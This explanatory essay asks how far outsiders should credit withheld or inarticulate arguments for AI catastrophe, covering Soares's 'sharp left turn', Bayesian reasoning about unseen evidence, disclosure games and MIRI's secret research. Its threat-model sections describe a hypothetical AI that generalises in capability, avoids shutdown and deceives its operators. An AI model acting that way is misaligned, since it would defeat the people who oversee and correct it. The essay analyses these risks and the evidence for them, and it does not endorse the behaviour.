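# Withheld reasoning and inarticulate intuition in arguments for AI catastrophe

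## The argument and the parts left unsaid

Some researchers and writers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to lead to catastrophe, possibly human extinction. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. They doubt that anyone knows how to align such a system, that is, make it pursue what its makers intend. They have published much of their case, but not all of it. Some hold that a full explanation could help someone build the dangerous system, and some say their confidence rests on an understanding they cannot put into words. Readers outside the field therefore have to decide how much to believe an argument with gaps in it.

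Many of the cases involve the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and essayist, co-founded it in 2000 under another name and remains its best-known thinker. His essays gave rise to LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion takes place. Nate Soares, a former software engineer, joined MIRI in 2014, became its executive director in 2015 and later became its president.

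### The sharp left turn

MIRI's case relies heavily on the claim that an AI system's abilities will extend to new domains more readily than its alignment will. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares called the moment when alignment fails to keep up the "sharp left turn". He expects that some team will eventually build an AI that performs well far outside its training conditions, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He thinks such a system could threaten the whole world more or less on its own. He does not assume that the AI rewrites its own code to get there, since humans far outstrip other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

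Soares's main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and appetites such as hunger and sexual desire helped them do so at the time. Once humans could reason about descendants, they kept the appetites and invented contraception. Soares expects a capable AI likewise to keep whatever drives its training instilled, rather than adopt the purpose its makers intended.

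To explain why this should happen, Soares uses the idea of an attractor, a state that a system tends toward from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. He thinks general ability is an attractor. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies them all, just as arithmetic underlies many facts about sharing out apples. On this view, training that goes far enough will tend to make a system generally competent, whatever the tasks were.

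A system with this kind of competence can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal, so the goal is what Soares calls a free parameter. He sees nothing of comparable strength that would pull the goal toward what people want. In his words, "There's no analogous alignment well to slide into."

Soares adds that the slide itself does damage. A capable system has a reason to keep running whatever its goal, since it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off. Rules that its trainers added, such as accepting shutdown or limiting its effects on the world, then conflict with its planning. He expects the planning to override the rules, much as learning arithmetic corrects a person's habitual errors in sums.

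He illustrates the sequence with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its staff train an AI in video games and simulations to pursue objectives they describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. Everything works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities grow rapidly. The training that stopped it from persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely carries over to new domains, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but the training to accept shutdown does not. The system begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where deception helps. If the story is right, good behaviour before the turn is weak evidence about behaviour after it.

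Soares does not think the problem is inherently hopeless. He compares it to other scientific fields that humanity has mastered, and says he is pessimistic because he believes almost nobody is working on the central difficulty.

Other researchers soon tried to put the claim in a more orderly form. Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, split it into three propositions:

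- An AI's capabilities will extend to many domains for which nobody optimised it.
- Alignment techniques that worked until then will fail during the transition.
- People will be unable to intervene, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot repair the alignment fast enough.

They treated as optional the claims that the capabilities all generalise at the same time and that they do so in a sudden jump. Soares's attractor picture supports the propositions about capabilities and failing techniques, but it gives much less support to the proposition that people could not intervene.

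### Why a step goes unstated

A step can be missing from an argument for quite different reasons, and a reader should respond differently to each.

Withheld reasoning is an argument that someone could state but chooses not to, usually because they judge it dangerous. MIRI made withholding a general practice in 2018, when it began to keep research results internal unless it decided to release them. The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard, or infohazard, as a risk that arises from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

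Two of Bostrom's types of information hazard bear directly on arguments about AI. An idea hazard exists when a general idea creates a risk even without detailed specifications. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. An attention hazard exists when merely pointing to an idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already in print. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through a vast number of possible methods, and public discussion of the most potent ones shortens that search. Similarly, an explanation of why one route to general ability will succeed where others fail could save a rival years of work, even if it contained no code.

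Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so anyone who withholds an argument as an information hazard assumes that the argument is sound. A reader who doubts the argument has the same grounds for doubting the hazard, and the claim of danger alone cannot remove that doubt. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. He did not try to work out how the harms of information compare with its benefits.

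A related worry is that work meant to improve a model's safety can also make it more intelligent in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, called this a capabilities externality. In one of their examples, making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, which increases its general ability. They therefore advised safety researchers to concentrate on honesty and on calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). They did not think greater capability was always bad, since it can help safety as well as harm it.

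Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about research methods. People who keep arguments private extend the idea to explanation, arguing that a sufficiently good account of how AI abilities will spread could double as advice on how to spread them. The extension is reasonable, but it lacks the original's safeguard. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure a method's effect on both its safety goal and standard indicators of ability, such as accuracy in recognising images. Outsiders can't run a comparable test on an unpublished argument, so the only estimate of its side effects comes from the person withholding it.

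Illegible intuition is a conviction that its holder reports but cannot set out in steps that others can check. For example, a commenter on the post by Soares quoted Ronny Fernandez, who had written on Twitter that he did not think the comparison with evolution was what had convinced the people who use it, and that it had not convinced him. His own reason was that ideal agency has a short description while human values do not, so a search for general intelligence will easily find agents of some kind but rarely one that people would be glad to have built. Others can examine this argument, but to support the premise that human values lack a short description, Fernandez offers only his long practice at finding short descriptions and his remark that values "just don't seem like the right sort of thing". He may be right, since skilled people often judge correctly before they can explain why, but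 a reader without the same practice cannot repeat the judgement.

In the remaining, more ordinary case, the holder of an argument could state it and sees no danger in doing so, but has not written it out, perhaps for lack of time or because earlier attempts persuaded nobody. A reader can ask for the argument, wait for it or try to reconstruct it. An unwritten argument still deserves some caution, because writing it down is one way its author discovers that a step does not hold.

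### Where the 2022 post belongs

*A central AI alignment problem* leaves most of its argument unwritten. Soares introduced it as a fragment of a larger post, which he had written with help from his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger. He was "not terribly happy with it" but let Bensinger publish it while he travelled, because he thought it was better than nothing.

Soares reports a common objection that before a small team could build an AI capable of killing everyone, a government or another large body would have a slightly weaker one and would use it to keep any single system from taking over. He answers that the arrival of humans broke sharply with what came before, and notes that humans with machines outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. His critics reply that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimiser, or that the decisive invention was culture, which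 an AI would find already in place. Soares does not address these replies. He goes on to describe the sharp left turn, and says that he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it".

Later in the 2022 post, Soares concedes that the reader may remain unconvinced. He says a fuller version would have to acknowledge that human engineers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust their training methods, and then explain why current proposals still do not look hopeful to him. He supplied part of this within weeks, in a sequel that went through other researchers' proposals. He does not suggest in the 2022 post that the missing material would be dangerous to publish. When a reader of the copy that Soares and Bensinger posted on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what to study first, the reply recommended two introductory texts and a website of explanatory articles,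 with the caveat that the site was poorly organised and a decent amount of it was still in draft.

The post also contains a trace of inarticulate intuition. In a footnote, Soares writes that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He describes those thresholds as "hopefully-I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it". Outsiders cannot hold him to such a test, because only he could say whether an AI had passed it.

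Commenters on LessWrong identified several of the missing steps. One accepted that thinking accurately has a logical structure and that pursuing goals coherently has another, which includes avoiding shutdown. But the commenter asked which "intuitions or theorems" lay behind the belief that an AI would acquire both together, rather than learning to think accurately well before it pursued goals coherently. The commenter compared this belief to the reasoning of someone before the industrial revolution who knew that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, and concluded that people who learned to harness enormous energy would soon create enormous quantities of matter. That conclusion is false because the conversion takes far more energy than humans can generate. If AI systems learn to think accurately long before they pursue goals coherently, there may be a period in which they do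 superhuman science without resisting control.

Another commenter pointed out that humans overtook other animals through the combined efforts of many individuals. On that reading, the evolutionary record supports the prediction that a population of AIs could outmatch humanity, but gives little evidence about whether one system could do so alone. A third doubted that the attractor exists, having looked for a secure foundation for good reasoning in places such as probability theory and the scientific method and found none.

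These are requests for argument, and Soares could presumably answer some of them without risk to anyone. The question about accurate thinking and goal pursuit is harder to classify, because a complete answer would be a theory of how general reasoning emerges in training, which is close to what someone trying to build AGI would want to know. Someone who simply hasn't written down an argument could therefore have reason to withhold a more detailed version of it.

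A sympathetic reader later tried to fill part of the gap, in a review titled *Sharp Left Turn*. The reviewer was surprised at how many people in the field had read Soares and missed the mechanism. In the reviewer's version, a neural network early in training is a loose collection of heuristics that together roughly serve some goal. Training pushes it toward a more coherent arrangement, which scores better because it pursues goals more effectively. But the coherent arrangement stores its goals differently, and nothing in training requires the new goals to match the old ones. This account of how alignment would fail is more specific than anything in the 2022 post, although the reviewer admitted to not having worked on the problem and not understanding it well.

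The reviewer also speculated that Soares had failed to get the idea across because it was hard to communicate, because he had put too little effort into the writing, because he had tried hard not to communicate something related, or because the post did not suit a general reader. The reviewer gave no evidence of deliberate omission, and Soares's own remarks point toward haste. Still, even a sympathetic reviewer who had spent much of 2023 explaining the idea to others could not tell which explanation was correct.

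Gaps of this kind are common in blog posts, but they matter here because Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. In 2025 they made that demand to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Asterisk's review of the book, *More Was Possible*, summarises the underlying story as one in which extinction is the default outcome of building a superintelligence and "Our only hope is not to try." A halt would burden many people who have never followed the debate and cannot question its participants.

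Soares wrote in 2022 that people who are sceptical now are liable to remain so until it is too late, because most of the advance warning he expects is evidence that is already available. He conceded that this was an inconvenient feature of his view. If he is right, a government cannot wait for a decisive experiment. It has to decide whether to act on the reasoning before anyone outside has been able to inspect all of it.

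## How much an unseen argument should count

When a researcher says "I have a good reason to expect catastrophe, but I cannot show it to you", the listener learns only that the researcher made this statement, and nothing about the reason itself. The listener can still use Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how a belief should change with new information, to calculate how much the statement should count. This requires estimating how likely the statement would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

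A listener might initially give the claim a probability of 10% and think that someone like this researcher would make the statement with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. In 1,000 such situations, the claim is true in 100, and the researcher makes the statement in 60 of those. The claim is false in the other 900, and the researcher makes the statement in 270 of those. The claim is true in 60 of the 330 cases where the researcher makes the statement, so the listener's belief should rise from 10% to about 18%.

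Suppose the researcher now shows the argument, and an argument this good is ten times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The listener's odds go from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. How far the belief moves depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, which is two for the bare statement and ten for the argument. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for arguments about AI.

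The gap between two and ten comes from people who make the statement without having a good argument. Suppose researchers have a good argument in 45% of the cases where the claim is true and in 4.5% of the cases where it is false. Suppose also that everyone with a good argument says so, and that 27% of those without one say so too, because they mistakenly think they have one. These assumptions reproduce the original 0.6 and 0.3. A listener who hears the statement should then think there is about a 26% chance that the speaker has a good argument. The claim has a probability of 53% if the speaker has one and 6% if not. The 6% is a little below the starting point because the lack of a good argument counts slightly against the claim. The listener's 18% is the weighted average of 53% and 6%.

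If only 1% of researchers without a good argument made the statement, hearing it would raise the listener's belief to about 48%, nearly as far as seeing the argument would. If all of them made it, hearing it would change nothing. So the listener should estimate how often people in the speaker's position are wrong about their private arguments, and past claims of secret insight can help with that. The speaker's certainty matters much less, because people who have misjudged their arguments feel certain too.

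Additional speakers add much evidence only if they reached their views separately. If five independent researchers each made the statement, the listener would move from 10% to 78%, because five likelihood ratios of two multiply to 32. If all five had read the same unpublished memo, or had persuaded one another, the combined ratio would stay close to two. Many of the people who expect catastrophe have read the same essays and worked in the same few organisations, so their agreement is closer to the second case.

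### Whether evidence of evidence is evidence

The calculation treats hearing that a good argument exists as a reason to believe its conclusion. In 2007, the philosopher Richard Feldman summarized this idea as "evidence of evidence is evidence." More precisely, evidence that there is evidence for a claim is evidence for that claim.

Tal and Comesaña's *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* begins with cases that make the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence" attractive. Someone who reads that cancer researchers have found strong evidence linking cancer to frequent phone use should become more confident of the link, even without knowing what the evidence is. Likewise, someone whose trusted adviser believes the end of the world is near should become more confident that it is, even without knowing the adviser's reasons.

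Feldman applied the principle to religious disagreement. A theist and an atheist may each have a private insight, or a sense of obviousness, that they cannot pass on, and each knows that the other has one. Feldman saw no basis for either to favour an insight just because it is their own. The same reasoning applies to intuitions about AI that people cannot articulate. A pessimist's intuition gives an outsider some reason for concern, and an equally experienced optimist's intuition gives some reason for less.

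Ordinary trust in other people may work in the same way. *Evidence of Evidence and Testimonial Reductionism* (2012) defends the view that a hearer needs some positive reason, beyond the speaker's word, to believe what a speaker says. Critics object that hearers rarely have enough such reasons. The paper replies that they typically do, because they have evidence about the speaker's evidence. For example, a neighbour who reports rain has presumably looked out of the window. An outsider who hears of a private argument about AI usually has no comparable knowledge of how the speaker arrived at it or what could have gone wrong.

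Feldman's slogan does not always hold. Fitelson's *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (2011) takes support to mean raising a probability and gives a counterexample with playing cards. Someone draws a card at random from a standard deck, and John knows which card it is. An onlooker learns only that the card is black. This doubles the chance that John knows it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and his knowing that would prove the card is an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace stays at 1 in 13.

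Fitelson also tested a natural repair, which requires that the clue and the evidence it points to together support the claim. Joe has a full head of white hair, which suggests that he is over 35, and being over 35 makes baldness more likely. But the white hair and the age together don't support the claim that Joe is bald, because the hair refutes it.

Tal and Comesaña accept the card example but think it does not count against the version of the principle that matters. Learning that the card is black makes it likelier that John knows it is the ace of spades, but no likelier that he has some proof that it is an ace. He has such proof only if the card is an ace, and the chance of that is 1 in 13 both before the clue (4 in 52) and after it (2 in 26). The version about having some proof is the one that applies to withheld arguments, because an outsider who hears "I have a good reason" learns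 that some reason exists, but not which one.

The philosopher William Roche changed the story so that John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. The clue that the card is black now doubles the chance that John has proof of an ace, but still doesn't change the chance that the card is an ace. Tal and Comesaña reply that the important question is whether the evidence exists, whoever holds it. If every researcher on a question announced excellent findings and then died before describing them, the announcement would still count as evidence, but Roche's clue bears only on who got to look. Similarly, a newcomer who gains access to an organisation's internal files is more likely to hold its private argument, but the argument is no more likely to be sound.

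Tal and Comesaña then found a problem with their own preferred version. The statement "There is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it did not rain" guarantees that there is evidence of rain, but it also rules out rain. They repaired the principle using the notion of a defeater, which is information that cancels the support one fact gives another. In the repaired version, evidence that there is evidence for a claim supports the claim unless it also defeats that support. For example, news that a researcher has a private argument would no longer support the argument's conclusion if it came with the news that every competent colleague who had seen the argument had found the same fatal error.

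They also explain how someone can know that strong evidence exists and be right to ignore it. If John has seen the queen of hearts, he knows that "the card is an ace or the queen of hearts" is true, and whatever card he has seen, he can make a true statement like this by naming it in place of the queen. Taken alone, the statement makes an ace 80% likely, because four of the five cards it allows are aces. So everyone knows in advance that John has evidence pointing strongly to an ace, but the sensible probability of an ace is still 1 in 13, because the evidence would be misleading for 48 of the 52 cards. In the same way, if clever people can construct an impressive case for catastrophe whether or not catastrophe is coming, the existence of such a case is no reason to expect it.

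The dispute continued after the repair. In *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, McCutcheon concludes that the objections of Roche and of the philosopher Luca Moretti fail, then offers one that he thinks succeeds. The dispute is about whether any general rule holds without exception, and a listener who applies Bayes' rule to a particular case doesn't need such a rule. In Fitelson's example, half of all aces are black and half of all other cards are black, so the likelihood ratio is one, and learning that a card is black doesn't change the probability that it is an ace.

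### When the argument comes into view

A listener who has heard the researcher's statement and later sees the argument should not count both. Multiplying the two ratios would give twenty and a belief of 69%, which is too high. In the worked example, everyone with a good argument says so, whether the claim is true or false, so the statement adds nothing once the listener has seen the argument. Probability theorists say that the argument screens off the statement, much as reading a thermometer makes a friend's report of the temperature redundant.

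Even a listener who knows everything about a speaker's standing has good reason to want the argument. Once the listener fully understands it, the speaker's standing adds little. In practice it still deserves some weight, because an experienced researcher is more likely to know of objections that the argument leaves out. How far to trust that experience depends on how the researcher acquired it.

When a speaker withholds an argument, listeners have only the speaker's word to rely on. That makes it fair to ask about the speaker's past predictions, motives and errors, which would be irrelevant if listeners could examine the argument themselves.

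### Arguments that arrive in part

Most people who withhold something about AI risk also publish a lot, so the listener usually has some evidence and knows there is more. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discussed this problem more than a decade before MIRI began to keep its results internal. It uses the example of a coin that comes up heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The listener's conclusion should depend on why the speaker mentioned those flips.

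If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 8:1 that the coin favours heads, because each head doubles the odds. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16:1 that the coin favours tails.

Yudkowsky's remaining case comes closest to a private conviction. The speaker might have resolved to mention the three flips only if the full record made it more than 98% likely that the coin favours heads. That requires at least eight heads out of ten, since seven give only 94%. The listener knows of three heads and can infer at least five more. Trust in an expert ought to work this way, and it depends entirely on the listener knowing that the speaker follows such a rule and applies it correctly.

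Yudkowsky's essay also describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can leave out inconvenient ones. In the comments, Yudkowsky described how a careful listener's probability that the box contains a diamond should change. It starts at one half and rises with each favourable sign the arguer lists, because each one rules out a shorter list. It then drops sharply when the arguer concludes, because the listener now knows no more signs are coming.

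Someone who ends an argument with "and there is more that I cannot tell you" asks the listener not to count the missing part against the case. The request is reasonable if the speaker really had to stop for a reason unrelated to the strength of the case. A commenter on the essay imagined an arguer who promises to explain why the diamond is in the box and is immediately struck by lightning. The commenter thought the listener's belief that the diamond is there should stay almost exactly at one half. Similarly, a real danger in publishing would explain why the speaker stopped, and so remove one reason for doubt, but the listener would still lack the missing evidence.

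The reason for withholding also affects how a reader should treat a weak published argument. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models each argument as a draw from a bell curve centred on the true state of the evidence. A mildly favourable argument should raise the listener's belief a little if arguments arrive at random, but if the listener thinks advocates have picked their best, it suggests that the rest are worse, and belief can reasonably fall.

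Advocates usually publish their strongest arguments. Someone who withholds arguments because they are dangerous claims to do the reverse, keeping the best ones private and publishing those that are safe. A reader who accepts this claim will not treat a weak public case as evidence of a weak private one. A reader who suspects that the author published the strongest arguments will conclude from the same text that the private case is probably weak too. The text alone cannot show which reader is right, because they disagree about how the author chose what to publish.

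Yudkowsky warned against using the selection of evidence as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows the subject and the best points on their own side can't assume that further favourable evidence exists. Selected evidence is most likely to mislead people who are hearing one side of a question for the first time. Courts reduce this danger by giving each side a motive to bring out what the other omits, but this doesn't work for a withheld argument, because the opposing side can't answer what it hasn't seen.

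### What silence is worth

Economists have used models called disclosure games to study how to interpret silence from people who know more than their audience. In these models, a speaker has information of a certain quality, wants the audience to think well of it, and can either reveal it or keep quiet. The audience can check whatever the speaker reveals, so the speaker cannot lie.

Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each showed in 1981 that listeners should treat silence as bad news when speakers lose nothing by revealing their arguments. Suppose the quality of arguments is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If listeners credited silent speakers with the average, 50, everyone whose argument scored above 50 would do better to reveal it. The remaining silent speakers would average 25, so everyone above 25 would reveal theirs too, and so on until only people with worthless arguments had any reason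 to stay quiet. A listener who understands this would rate an unrevealed argument at zero.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process stops short if some speakers cannot reveal anything and listeners cannot tell who they are. In the AI case, these are the people whose arguments really would be dangerous to publish. Let *h* be the share of speakers who cannot disclose, and assume for now that their arguments average 50, like everyone else's. Let *t* be the value that listeners put on silence. Speakers who can disclose do so if their argument is better than *t* and stay quiet if it is worse. Those who choose silence make up a fraction (1 − *h*) × *t*/100 of all speakers, and their arguments average *t*/2.

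Listeners who reason correctly set *t* equal to the true average among everyone who is silent:

*t* = [50*h* + (1 − *h*)(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [*h* + (1 − *h*)(*t*/100)]

Writing *x* for *t*/100 and rearranging gives (1 − *h*)*x*² + 2*hx* − *h* = 0. Its positive solution is *x* = √*h*/(1 + √*h*), so silence is worth 100·√*h*/(1 + √*h*). It follows that a fraction √*h* of the silent speakers are unable to disclose.

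| Share of all speakers who cannot disclose | Value of silence (0 to 100) | Share of silent speakers who truly cannot disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | none silent except those with worthless arguments |
| 1% | 9 | 10% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% |
| 50% | 41 | 71% |
| 100% | 50 | 100% |

A listener who believes that a quarter of speakers face a real hazard should assume that half of the silent ones are hiding a weak argument. If the listener believes that only one speaker in a hundred faces a hazard, that share rises to nine in ten. In this model, silence should never count for more than an average argument, even if every speaker is honest and unable to speak.

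Assuming that dangerous arguments are only of average quality is unfair to people who withhold them because they are hazardous. Bostrom's definition counts only true information as a hazard, so hazardous arguments are probably better than average. Suppose again that a quarter of speakers cannot disclose their arguments, but that those arguments all score above 50 and average 75. The same reasoning then gives silence a value of about 41 instead of 33. The increase is modest because people with weak arguments can still stay silent too.

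If someone with a poor argument could just as easily say "I have an excellent argument that I cannot show you," listeners should give the claim no more weight than silence. It deserves more weight when the speaker has something to lose by making it or when it can be checked, for example because a person the listener trusts has seen the argument and would say so if it were bad.

An organisation that publishes nothing by default withholds its good results as well as its bad ones, so its silence about any one result tells outsiders very little. In the model, *h* approaches 100% and the value of silence approaches 50. Outsiders should still ask why the organisation adopted this rule, because an organisation with weak results would find it convenient.

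### How people respond to silence and secrecy

Listeners do not necessarily reason as the models assume. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in laboratory experiments where a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acted. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

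The senders appear to have understood this, since how much they withheld was strongly related to what they believed receivers would do, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Senders therefore have more reason to keep quiet when receivers are trusting. The disclosure model shows how this would work if a quarter of speakers were unable to disclose. If listeners assume that a silent speaker's argument scores 50, speakers who can disclose will stay silent whenever their arguments score below 50. The silent speakers' arguments then average 35, so listeners overrate them by 15 points. A column on VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence implies.

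People may learn from feedback to be suspicious of silence, but withheld arguments about AI catastrophe provide little feedback. A customer who buys a bad product finds out within weeks what the seller left out, while someone who trusts a withheld argument about extinction may wait decades for the outcome and may never see the argument.

Secrecy can also make information seem better than it is. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, ran three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In the second, participants read documents that appeared to come from the State Department and the National Security Council, and judged them to be of higher quality when they were secret.

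The researchers gave more detail in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, an article in The New York Times. In one experiment, participants read two government policy papers from 1995, one from each body. Across the studies, people rated identical information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled "secret". They also tended to think a national security decision was wiser when it was based on information labeled that way.

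People may have a sensible reason for giving secret documents more credit. Governments often classify their most valuable intelligence, so a secret document in this field may well be better on average than a public one. But it is a mistake to keep giving credit for secrecy after reading the document. By then the reader can judge its quality directly, so the label should add little, just as an author's reputation should add little once the reader can see the argument.

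A related study, *Unnamed but Reassuring*, tested anonymous sources instead of secret documents. In two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, people supported a government's use of covert action more when a message came from an unnamed official than when it named its source. The effect came through people's inferences about whether the action would succeed, and party loyalty did not explain it. This suggests that people can also take an official's anonymity as a sign of reliable inside knowledge, though the study does not replicate the secrecy experiments.

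All of this evidence about secrecy comes from foreign policy, where listeners know that an institution with rules and trained staff decides what to classify. In the debate over AI, the person who calls an argument too dangerous to publish is often the person who thought of it. A listener who trusts that judgment as much as a government classification would be relying on a review that nobody has carried out.

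## MIRI's unpublished research programme, 2017 to 2020

Outsiders can rarely check how a private conviction about AI turned out. MIRI's research between 2017 and 2020 is a partial exception, because its staff said publicly that they were excited about the work, withheld the details, and later reported how it had gone.

The programme grew out of Agent Foundations, a research agenda that MIRI published in 2014 on mathematical questions about idealised reasoners, such as how a system can reason well about a larger world that contains it. In 2017 MIRI opened a new set of research directions alongside that agenda, and it described them in November 2018 in *2018 Update*. Soares published the post under his name, though several colleagues wrote parts of it. He also announced in it that MIRI would keep most of its results internal.

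### What MIRI disclosed

Soares said that the purpose of the research was "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, about which his thoughts at ten were muddled, as were those of even the best mathematicians in 1700. By twenty he could think about it clearly because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked hard to develop. He thought that people who worry about AI, himself included, were still confused about what it means for a system to optimise something, or for its makers to aim it at a goal.

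He named three themes in the new work:

- The team was looking for new foundations for optimisation. Most modern AI relies on gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a network in many small steps, each of which reduces its errors. Nobody can easily see how the resulting network works. MIRI wanted a method that would apply as broadly but produce systems that people could understand and align from the start. It did not try to match gradient descent for speed or efficiency.
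- The team was trying to find parts of thinking that people could recognise as thinking when they looked inside the machine, without going back to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI.
- The team was running experiments on alignment problems that Soares considered deeper than any that researchers had yet tested in software.

The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language built around mathematical functions, and often thought about the code in terms of type theory, which studies the kinds of object that a program or proof may combine. Soares said that MIRI could now use excellent engineers, whereas its earlier research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. He also warned that the new algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon.

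Beyond this general description, MIRI disclosed almost nothing. It did not say what the alternative to gradient descent was or which alignment problems the team was testing. Soares acknowledged that many ways of attempting such a thing are "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", and said that MIRI believed its own had a chance. Readers had no way to tell MIRI's approach from the doomed ones.

Soares said the team was confident because its ideas kept opening up new lines of inquiry and connecting work that had seemed unrelated. While working on the new directions, he had also stumbled on a solution to an older MIRI problem. Researchers can reasonably be encouraged by such things, but a theory can keep producing new ideas without ever producing a usable method. Soares granted that most people outside MIRI would probably see the work as having no practical interest. He also conceded that, for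 the moment, the case that the team was becoming less confused rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. The team had seen far more of the research than anyone else, but had not yet seen the kind of evidence that would have settled the matter. They nevertheless predicted that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

Outsiders could respond only to the programme's outline. After *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong, one commenter doubted that any replacement for neural networks could be simple, because a model that recognises cats has to be complicated whatever its form. Another thought that MIRI was using "optimisation" for two activities with little in common: finding the highest or lowest value of a function, and acting on the world to satisfy preferences. Readers of the thread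 could not tell whether each objection was fatal to the programme or missed its point.

### Reasons for secrecy

Before giving his reasons, Soares said that he would convey what he believed, "but not necessarily why". He was not offering an argument that would lead any rational person to adopt the same policy. Readers therefore received neither the research nor a full case for withholding it, but the reasons he did give show that fear of helping others build AGI was only one of several motives.

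Soares explained that fear with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's discoveries turned out to be like that, Soares thought, it should share them as widely as possible. Probability theory does not enable anyone to classify pictures, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, publishing them might speed up the development of AGI. Soares thought nobody could predict which kind of insight the research would produce, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

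The worry also depends on timelines. If existing methods were already close to AGI, new concepts from a small nonprofit would have little time to affect progress, and secrecy would matter less. Views within MIRI varied, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

This is a much weaker claim than that MIRI had found something dangerous. Soares wrote that it was "not unreasonable to be anxious" about the possibility, and that some of the fears might look paranoid or silly on reflection. MIRI's record suggests that little was needed to prompt such fears. Its researchers had checked whether logical induction was dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, noted in the 2018 announcement that it involved a moderate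 amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

MIRI also wanted its researchers to think freely. Soares reported that many of them, including him, flinched from new ideas when they had not yet worked out whether those ideas might help others build AGI. They had tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would leave without a slow process and general consent, and reported that their brainstorming ranged further there. The evidence is the researchers' own impressions, with no comparison of what they produced. The effect is still plausible, and one commenter on LessWrong recognised it from work on biological threats, where researchers avoid discussing defences in public in case doing so prompts an attacker. Because researchers need the promise of privacy before they know what they will find, it would help them even if they never found anything dangerous.

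Focus was a lesser consideration, which Soares said MIRI would not have treated as major by itself. He observed that people working alone or in isolated places have often done the early work in a science, perhaps because they did not have to keep translating their ideas into other people's terms. He also cited company founders who had valued working in secret. This persuaded Ben Pace, another LessWrong commenter, who thought the policy very bad for building a research field but sensible for an organisation that cared only about its own progress.

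The remaining reason was that Soares expected little benefit from sharing half-formed ideas. Writing takes time, and he had repeatedly met people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood their purpose. He compared MIRI's research at the time to the journal of Michael Faraday, who discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena in the nineteenth century. Faraday was guided by an intuition that he could not formalise and could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later studied this work and condensed it into a few equations that other scientists could use. Soares thought that most practical scientists could wait for the equations, and that Faraday had no need to persuade anyone to read his journal.

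The analogy supports the idea that a person can hold mostly correct intuitions for years without being able to state them. It gives less support to keeping the notes private. By Soares's own account, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, which he could not have done if Faraday had shared his notebooks only with colleagues. Others could also observe the results of Faraday's experiments, whatever they thought of his intuitions. And historians remember Faraday because his intuition turned out to be right, so the analogy doesn't help estimate how many researchers felt just as strongly that they were on the right track but were mistaken.

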